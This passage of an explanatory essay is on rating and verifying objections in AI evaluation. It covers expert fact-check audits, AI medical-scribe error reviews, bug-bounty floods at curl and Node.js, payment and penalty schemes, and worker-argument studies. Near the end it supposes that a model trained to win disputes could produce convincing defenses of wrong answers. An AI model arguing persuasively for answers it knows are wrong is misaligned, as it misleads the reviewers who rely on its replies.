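*DeepFact* also contains an experiment that resembles a single-objection rule with a check. Specialists with PhD-level expertise labeled claims from AI-written reports on subjects in which they had published. Among these claims, the researchers hid 143 with known answers, including 120 with planted errors. Working alone, the specialists labeled only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, so most of their mistakes must have been planted errors they missed.

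An AI agent then checked the same claims. If it disagreed with the existing label, it had to submit evidence, and the specialist changed the label only if this evidence was stronger than the original reasoning. After three rounds with increasingly capable agents, 90.9% of the labels on the hidden claims were right.

In the published results of the first round, specialists who were wrong accepted the agent's correct challenge on 32 of 40 claims (80%). Specialists who were right gave way to a mistaken challenge on four of 23 claims (17%). On another 16 claims, both the agent and the specialist were wrong, and the labels stayed wrong.

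These rates can replace the invented ones in the earlier example, in which five raters each notice 20% of errors and object to 5% of correct answers. If reviewers accept 80% of sound objections and 17% of false ones, the rule rejects about 58% of flawed answers and 4% of correct ones. When 10% of answers are flawed, about 60% of the rejections are right, and there are about 80 wrong labels per 1,000 answers. That is far fewer than the 236 without a check, but only modestly fewer than the 100 from approving every answer. The rates come from a small number of claims. The specialists were also reviewing challenges to their own verdicts, so an independent reviewer might do better. Some of the challenges were attempts to clear claims that a specialist had called unsupported, rather than objections.

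The researchers tried a stricter rule that changed a label only if an AI auditor agreed with the specialist. Accuracy in the second round of challenges rose from 86% to 88%, but in the third it fell from 90.9% to 90.2%, a difference of one claim. Requiring the auditor's agreement apparently blocked some good corrections as well as bad ones.

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues also compared their checker with the human labels in older fact-checking datasets and re-examined the disagreements. This raised the checker's estimated accuracy from 84.6% to 94.7% on a dataset of scientific claims. On a general dataset, where people relabeled disputed claims without knowing the earlier verdicts, it rose from 82.0% to 93.0%. The researchers attributed well over half of the disagreements to problems with the human labels or the claims, some of which were too vague to verify. But because they re-examined only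 the disagreements, the checker's score could not fall, and any mistakes it shared with the human annotators still counted as correct.

### The same objections under two standards of proof

Reviewers who accept the same source can still disagree about how much proof an objection needs. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial AI scribes, which draft a clinician's notes from a medical consultation. The scribes produced 565 notes from 142 consultations, none involving real patients. The transcript of each consultation showed what people had said, so there was rarely any doubt about which source to trust.

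Claude Opus 5 searched every note 12 times and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which it considered 5,898 important enough to review. Two AI reviewers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, then read the full note and transcript for each objection. They were instructed to refute it if they could defensibly do so or if they were uncertain. A third model decided when they disagreed. Of the 5,898 objections, 618 (10.5%) survived.

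The researchers had Claude Opus 5 review a sample of 1,295 objections again under a more lenient instruction. It told the model to keep an objection if a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected, even if the error was minor or arguable. The model, notes and transcripts were the same, but the share of objections confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%, and the share of notes with at least one confirmed error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. Switching models had a much smaller effect, since GPT-5.5 confirmed 17.8% of the objections under the strict instruction.

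The strict instruction requires more certainty than the other one, and it also excludes errors with no clinical importance and departures that are normal in medical notes. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the change came from requiring more certainty and how much came from these exclusions. A rating scheme can distinguish the two by asking the reviewer separately whether the objection is true and whether it matters.

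The strict reviewers confirmed some types of objection far more often than others:

| Alleged error | Objections reviewed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or measured value | 115 | 32.2% |
| Invented content | 395 | 24.6% |
| Missing fact | 1,284 | 6.1% |
| Text under the wrong heading | 887 | 5.2% |
| Plan or possibility recorded as done or definite | 552 | 4.5% |

A wrong dose is easy to establish. In one consultation, the clinician prescribed up to two 500 mg tablets of paracetamol four times a day, but the note recorded 500 mg up to four times a day, half the prescribed maximum. The right place for a sentence in a note is more debatable, so a reviewer looking for a defense can usually find one. In the sample, the share of objections about misplaced text that were confirmed rose from 4.3% under the strict procedure to 88.5% under the lenient instruction.

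But the objections that are hardest to prove can still be important. One error in the last row of the table is a note that listed an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, as performed when the clinic had not yet arranged it. A doctor who relied on that note might not order the test. A strict standard favors errors that are easy to check, so it can let dangerous ones through.

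### A refused objection may still be right

A physician on the research team reviewed 30 of the objections without knowing the AI reviewers' decisions. The AI reviewers had confirmed 21 of them, and the physician upheld 20 of those. The exception concerned a patient's reason for stopping a medication, where the recording was too unclear to prove the note wrong. The AI reviewers had rated the other nine objections as important but refused them, and the physician judged all nine to be genuine failures. A clinician with no other role in the study reviewed a different sample and upheld all 12 confirmed objections and all four refused ones.

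In one of those four cases, a warning about meningitis mentioned a rash that doesn't fade under pressure. The note recorded this as the patient's own symptom, although the patient's rash did fade. Both AI reviewers rejected the objection.

The 13 refused objections are too few to show that most of the 1,697 in the group they came from were right. The researchers didn't include any objections they knew to be false. The two clinicians rejected only one of 46 objections between them, so they may have tended to accept whatever they were shown. In a separate exercise, the physician considered ten refused objections about missing facts and judged eight of the refusals fair and two impossible to decide.

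Even so, the reasons for refusal show that the refused objections were seldom false. GPT-5.5 classified 40 refused objections about missing facts. In 26 of them, the fact was unimportant or didn't need to be in that kind of note. In ten, it appeared elsewhere in the note, which some grading schemes would still count as an omission. GPT-5.5 considered another three to be real errors that the reviewers should have confirmed, but the physician saw those three in the separate exercise and judged the refusals fair. Only one objection cited a missing fact that wasn't in the transcript.

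An objection that meets a strict standard can justify labeling an answer "wrong", but failing to meet that standard doesn't show that the answer is correct. If the earlier approvals stand whenever an objection is refused, raising the standard leads to fewer false rejections but more missed errors. It would be better for reviewers to record whether they found the objection false or merely unproven and, if it is unproven, to withhold the label until an expert can look at it. However, the withheld answers will mostly be difficult ones, so the remaining data will make the task look easier than it is.

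Reviewers also need to be free to reject both sides of a dispute. In *Peerify* (2026), a person settled disagreements between two AI models about whether the evidence supported claims in peer reviews. In about one case in ten, the person rejected both models' verdicts and gave a different one.

### Deciding whether an error matters

Suppose a reliable census gives the town's population as 47,950. An objection to "48,000" is then true, but most people would accept the rounding unless the task had asked for an exact figure. The grading standard has to specify how much rounding is acceptable, because no source can settle that.

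Many bad objections are mistaken about importance or quality rather than fact. *PremiseCheck* (2026) examines 178 peer review comments that experts had judged incorrect. GPT-5.5 classified 65 of them as factual errors, 92 as errors of judgment and 21 as unclear. If this classification is roughly right, checking sources would expose only about a third of such comments.

Written definitions of severity make these judgments more consistent but still leave room for disagreement. Fox and colleagues graded each confirmed error by whether it could affect a patient's care, only degraded the record, or had no plausible consequence. When clinicians used the same definitions to grade a sample, the physician on the research team gave four of 20 errors a more serious grade than the AI had, and the independent clinician gave three of 12 a less serious one. They never differed from the AI by more than one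 grade, but if only the most serious grade makes an answer "wrong", a one-grade difference can change the label.

The threshold matters most for long answers, because they give raters more to object to. Notes in the sample averaged 8.9 confirmed errors under the lenient instruction and 1.2 under the full strict procedure. If any one of these errors were enough to fail a note, nearly every note would fail, and a note with a halved dose would get the same label as one with a misplaced sentence. Developers could instead record every confirmed error with its severity and fail a note only for serious ones.

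Verdicts on facts and verdicts on importance may also need to be combined differently. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, a verdict backed by evidence takes precedence over "not enough information", but a majority vote decides importance. The same division would suit a single-objection rule. One rater may have found a fact that everyone else missed, but there is much less reason to let that rater alone decide how serious the error is.

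## Do penalties, rewards and a right of reply reduce false demonstrations?

The checks described so far begin after a rater objects. Financial incentives can work earlier, by influencing which objections raters decide to make. A scheme might pay raters for objections that reviewers uphold and charge them for objections they reject.

### When does it pay to object?

Let R be the reward, L the penalty and p the rater's estimate of the chance that reviewers will uphold the objection. Objecting pays on average when

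pR > (1 − p)L, which is the same as p > L / (R + L).

With a $10 reward and a $5 penalty, a rater must be more than one-third confident to expect a gain, the same threshold as for a hack on Codeforces.

Suppose raters are considering 100 objections. They are 90% confident about 40 of them, 60% about another 30 and 20% about the last 30. If their confidence is accurate, 60 of the objections are sound (36, 18 and 6). With perfect reviewers and a $10 reward, they would file these:

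| Penalty | Confidence needed | Sound objections filed | False objections filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 60 | 40 |
| $5 | 33% | 54 | 16 |
| $20 | 67% | 36 | 4 |

The $5 penalty is worthwhile because it prevents 24 false objections and only six sound ones. Raising it to $20 prevents another 12 false objections but also 18 more sound ones, all from raters who were unsure but more likely right than wrong.

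The larger penalty looks even worse if reviewers are reasonably accurate. Suppose they uphold 90% of sound objections and 10% of false ones, which doesn't change what the raters file. Raising the penalty from $5 to $20 then prevents about one false rejection and loses 16 real finds. With a decent check in place, a penalty mainly saves reviewers' time.

If reviewers can err, p is the chance that they uphold the objection, which may differ from the chance that the rater is right. Even with the $5 penalty, a rater who is certain of a subtle error loses 50 cents on average by objecting if reviewers have only a 30% chance of recognizing it. Reviewers who are too lenient encourage false objections instead. If they uphold 20% of false objections, inventing one is profitable on average if the penalty is below $2.50.

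Penalties also do not deter confident mistakes. A rater who overlooked the word "distinct" may be 95% sure that Answer A is wrong, and would then object at every penalty in the table.

### Paying challengers to check a computation

*How to verify computation with a rational network* (Jain, Saxena and colleagues, 2016) sets out a scheme like this for computing, a forerunner of Truebit, a system for checking computations on a blockchain. Someone posts a problem too big for their own machine, and a stranger, the prover, posts a solution and a deposit. A few randomly chosen challengers, who have also paid deposits, then check the solution.

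If no challenger objects, the network accepts the solution and each challenger gets a small payment. If one objects, that challenger and the prover play a "verification game", and the loser pays the winner a large penalty. If the challenger wins, the network rejects the solution, whatever the other challengers thought. After a false alarm, the checking starts again.

The game for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) is short. Each entry in the result is a sum of products. Suppose one entry should be 2×4 + 3×1 + 1×5 = 16, but the prover wrote 15. The challenger points to the entry and lists the running totals 0, 8, 11, 16. The prover can win only by naming a wrong step in that list, and there isn't one. If the prover had correctly written 16 and a careless challenger had listed 0, 8, 12, 17, the prover would win by naming the second step, because 8 + 3 is 11, not 12. The network only has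 to check one addition.

For longer computations, the challenger publishes snapshots of the computer's state at regular intervals. The prover picks an interval whose end doesn't follow from its beginning, and the challenger publishes finer snapshots of that interval. If each round divides the interval into 100 parts, three rounds narrow the dispute from a million steps to one.

Challengers also need a reason to look for errors when errors are rare. In one example by Jain, Saxena and colleagues, the prize for finding an error is 50 times the pay for checking. A challenger who thinks the chance of an error is 1 in 5,000 expects the prize to add just 1% to that pay, too little to make careful checking worthwhile. The researchers therefore favor contracts that pay challengers enough to redo the whole computation. As models improve, raters would face the same problem, so a scheme should pay them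 for careful checking as well as for upheld objections.

Several features would suit rating work. A single challenger can open a dispute, the two sides have to narrow it to one point, and the judge rules only on that point. The heavy penalties are harder to transfer. The main theorem assumes that each input has exactly one correct output, and anyone can replay the computation, so an honest player with enough time and computing power should always win. But an honest rater can lose because the task was ambiguous or the reviewer was mistaken.

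Even when computations can be replayed, the deposit is hard to set. Jain, Saxena and colleagues warn that a low deposit attracts cheats and a high one may keep out honest people who can't afford it. Their argument, which they didn't test on people, also assumes that participants try to maximize their earnings.

### What happened to curl's bug bounty

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding security flaws in software, give some evidence about real objectors. One confirmed report is enough to establish a flaw, no matter how many developers read the code and saw nothing wrong. The project's maintainers decide which reports to confirm.

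The open-source project curl, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, ran a bug bounty from April 2019 to January 2026. It received 477 reports in the first five and a half years. About 15% identified real vulnerabilities, 19% identified ordinary bugs and 65% identified neither. In 2025 the share of confirmed vulnerabilities fell below 5%, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) by Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder. AI models generated many of the bad reports. Three or four members of the seven-person team spent half an hour to three hours each on every report.

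The rewards ran from about $500 for a minor flaw to almost $5,000 for a serious one, and there was hardly any penalty for a bad report. HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports, lowered the reporter's reputation score, but newcomers could open another account. A report with a 5% chance of earning $500 is worth $25 on average, a good return for a few minutes' work with a chatbot.

Stenberg tried several deterrents. LWN, a news site covering open-source software, reports that he asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but that they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Bans failed because people opened new accounts, and public shaming helped only somewhat. He decided against an entry fee, partly because it would also deter some people who had found real problems. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards.

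The flood of reports had largely stopped by March, Stenberg wrote when curl returned to HackerOne after a month of taking reports elsewhere. But in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), published that April, he reported about twice as many submissions as in 2025. Of these, 15–16% were real vulnerabilities, which works out to at least six times as many confirmed vulnerabilities as before.

The end of the rewards may not explain the change, because reporters also had better AI. When someone asked Stenberg what he had changed, he replied under his username, bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Other projects that paid bounties, including Ruby and Rails, had seen no comparable surge in 2025, so money alone doesn't explain the bad reports. The case shows that people will keep making sound objections without a reward, at least when good tools make flaws easy to find.

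Many of the reports that curl turns down describe real bugs that aren't vulnerabilities. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg says about 43% of that year's reports were "just a bug". The same post covers 45 findings from an AI scanner. Five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs and three weren't bugs at all. The last flagged correct code, and its recommended fix would have introduced the flaw it warned about. A penalty for every unconfirmed vulnerability would have punished 36 useful findings along with the four bad ones.

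### Keeping out reporters, or asking them for more

Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs, tried to control who could report. It usually received six or seven reports a month, according to the software company NodeSource. Between mid-December 2025 and mid-January 2026, it received more than 30 invalid reports, according to the OpenJS Foundation (2026), which supports the project.

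Node.js began to require a minimum reputation score from people reporting vulnerabilities (*New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*, 2026). Newcomers could at first send a limited number of reports without one, but from February 19 they had to contact the team through a chat channel instead. Unlike a ban, a minimum score still works against someone who opens a new account, but it also hinders every newcomer whose report is correct. The project still received 65 reports in March, though there might have been more without the rule.

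Node.js later required reproducible examples to be in JavaScript, so volunteers no longer had to translate them before testing a claim. The OpenJS Foundation says this change removed a whole category of wasted work. Stenberg has seen something similar at curl, where contributed code causes less trouble than security reports because nobody has to read it until it has passed about 200 automated jobs. For rating work, asking for a demonstration a program can run is probably a better first defense than a fine. Careless objections then take more effort, and a rater who is right but unsure loses nothing by trying.

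### Letting raters argue with each other

Raters might also drop false objections if they see the opposing argument. *MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) tested this with online workers who had to decide whether a sentence implied that a person had lived in a place. The researchers deliberately chose hard sentences, and the rules were tricky. For example, a national official counted as living in the country, but working in a city didn't count as living there.

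In one experiment, 51 workers only answered the questions, and 59% of their answers were right. Another 116 also explained each answer, read an argument for the opposite one and could then change their minds. Their accuracy was 66% before reconsidering and 71% after, so the opposing arguments account for only about five points. The rest of the 12-point gap between the groups may have come from having to explain their answers, or from differences in who finished the longer task.

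The small net gain can result from many changes in both directions. In an early prototype, almost as many workers abandoned a right answer after reading a bad argument as corrected a wrong one after reading a good argument, though Drapeau and colleagues don't give the counts. Workers whose own explanations were relatively complex, by a standard readability formula, improved from 63% to 78% accuracy after reconsidering. When the researchers used such workers in the full procedure and weighted their answers by estimated reliability, accuracy reached 84%, compared with 58% for a simple majority vote without arguments.

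Better writing made arguments more persuasive but not clearly more reliable. Workers changed their answer 20% of the time after reading another worker's argument and 46% after reading one by the researchers. About the same share of changes led to the right answer in both cases. Final accuracy was 80% with the researchers' arguments and 71% with the workers' arguments, but that difference could be due to chance.

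Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2019), in *Cicero*, replaced the single argument with a live conversation. They trained workers to recognize good arguments, gave them short names for the rules to cite, and then paired workers who disagreed. On the same kind of task, conversation raised accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for a single written argument. In 18% of the cases where workers changed an answer, they did so because they had learned something about the task's rules. Conversation can therefore correct misreadings of the rules, which a penalty can't.

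Their second task was a word puzzle with seven to ten possible answers. Twelve workers' accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. Each worker answered seven questions, so 83 of the 84 final answers were right, and at most one worker could have been talked out of a right answer and stayed wrong. This is the best result for argument in either study, but the researchers had chosen puzzles with one clearly best answer and paid workers a bonus for holding it at the end. Chen and colleagues don't report how many people switched from right to wrong on the harder language task. Discussion there was also slow, taking an average of 225 seconds of a worker's time, compared with 14 seconds for reconsidering after one written argument.

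Both studies measured how well people answered after arguing, and neither let a single objection decide the outcome. In *MicroTalk*, if the first worker to disagree reads the opposing argument and gives in, the system deletes that worker's own argument, so nobody else sees it. This would be harmful under a single-objection rule, because a lone rater with a sound objection might also give in. A reviewer should therefore still look at any demonstration that a rater withdraws after hearing a reply.

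### Should someone defend the answer?

The answer's author, or an AI model acting for the author, could respond before the reviewer decides. This clearly helps when the objection rests on a simple mistake. For example, a defender of Answer A only has to quote the word "distinct". Authors can do this quickly, as the engineers at Meta did.

A defender can also be persuasive when the objection is right. Many people in the *MicroTalk* prototype were persuaded by bad arguments, and a language model can write a fluent defense of almost anything. Training a model to win such disputes could make the problem worse, because it would reward convincing defenses of wrong answers as well as right ones.

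Whether replies help depends on how often they defeat each kind of objection. Return to the five raters who each notice 20% of errors and object to 5% of correct answers, with one answer in ten flawed. If reviewers uphold 80% of sound objections and 20% of false ones, there are about 86 wrong labels per 1,000 answers. Now suppose that replies overturn half of the false objections that reviewers would have upheld:

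| Share of upheld sound objections that replies also overturn | Flawed answers rejected | Wrong labels per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No replies allowed | 58% | 86 |
| One-tenth | 54% | 68 |
| Half | 34% | 88 |

These rates are invented, and neither *MicroTalk* nor *Cicero* measured how replies affect a reviewer. But the last row shows how a right of reply could seem harmless if judged by the total number of wrong labels, yet let through many more flawed answers.

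A restriction like the one in the matrix game could limit the danger. The prover in that game can win only by naming a step that the network can check, not by arguing that the challenger is unqualified or that the result looks reasonable. Similarly, a defender of an answer could be required to identify which condition for a valid demonstration was not met and point to the evidence, such as the input limit that the test breaks or the words that the rater misquoted. The reviewer would check that point and ignore the rest of the reply.

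Some disputes, such as whether an omission in a proof is serious, can't be reduced to a point that anyone can check. In these cases, the rater should be able to answer the defender's reply, because otherwise the defender gets the last word. It would also help if reviewers recorded a provisional verdict before reading the reply. If they often change a verdict from "sound" to "false", an expert can check a sample of those cases to see whether the replies were right or only convincing.
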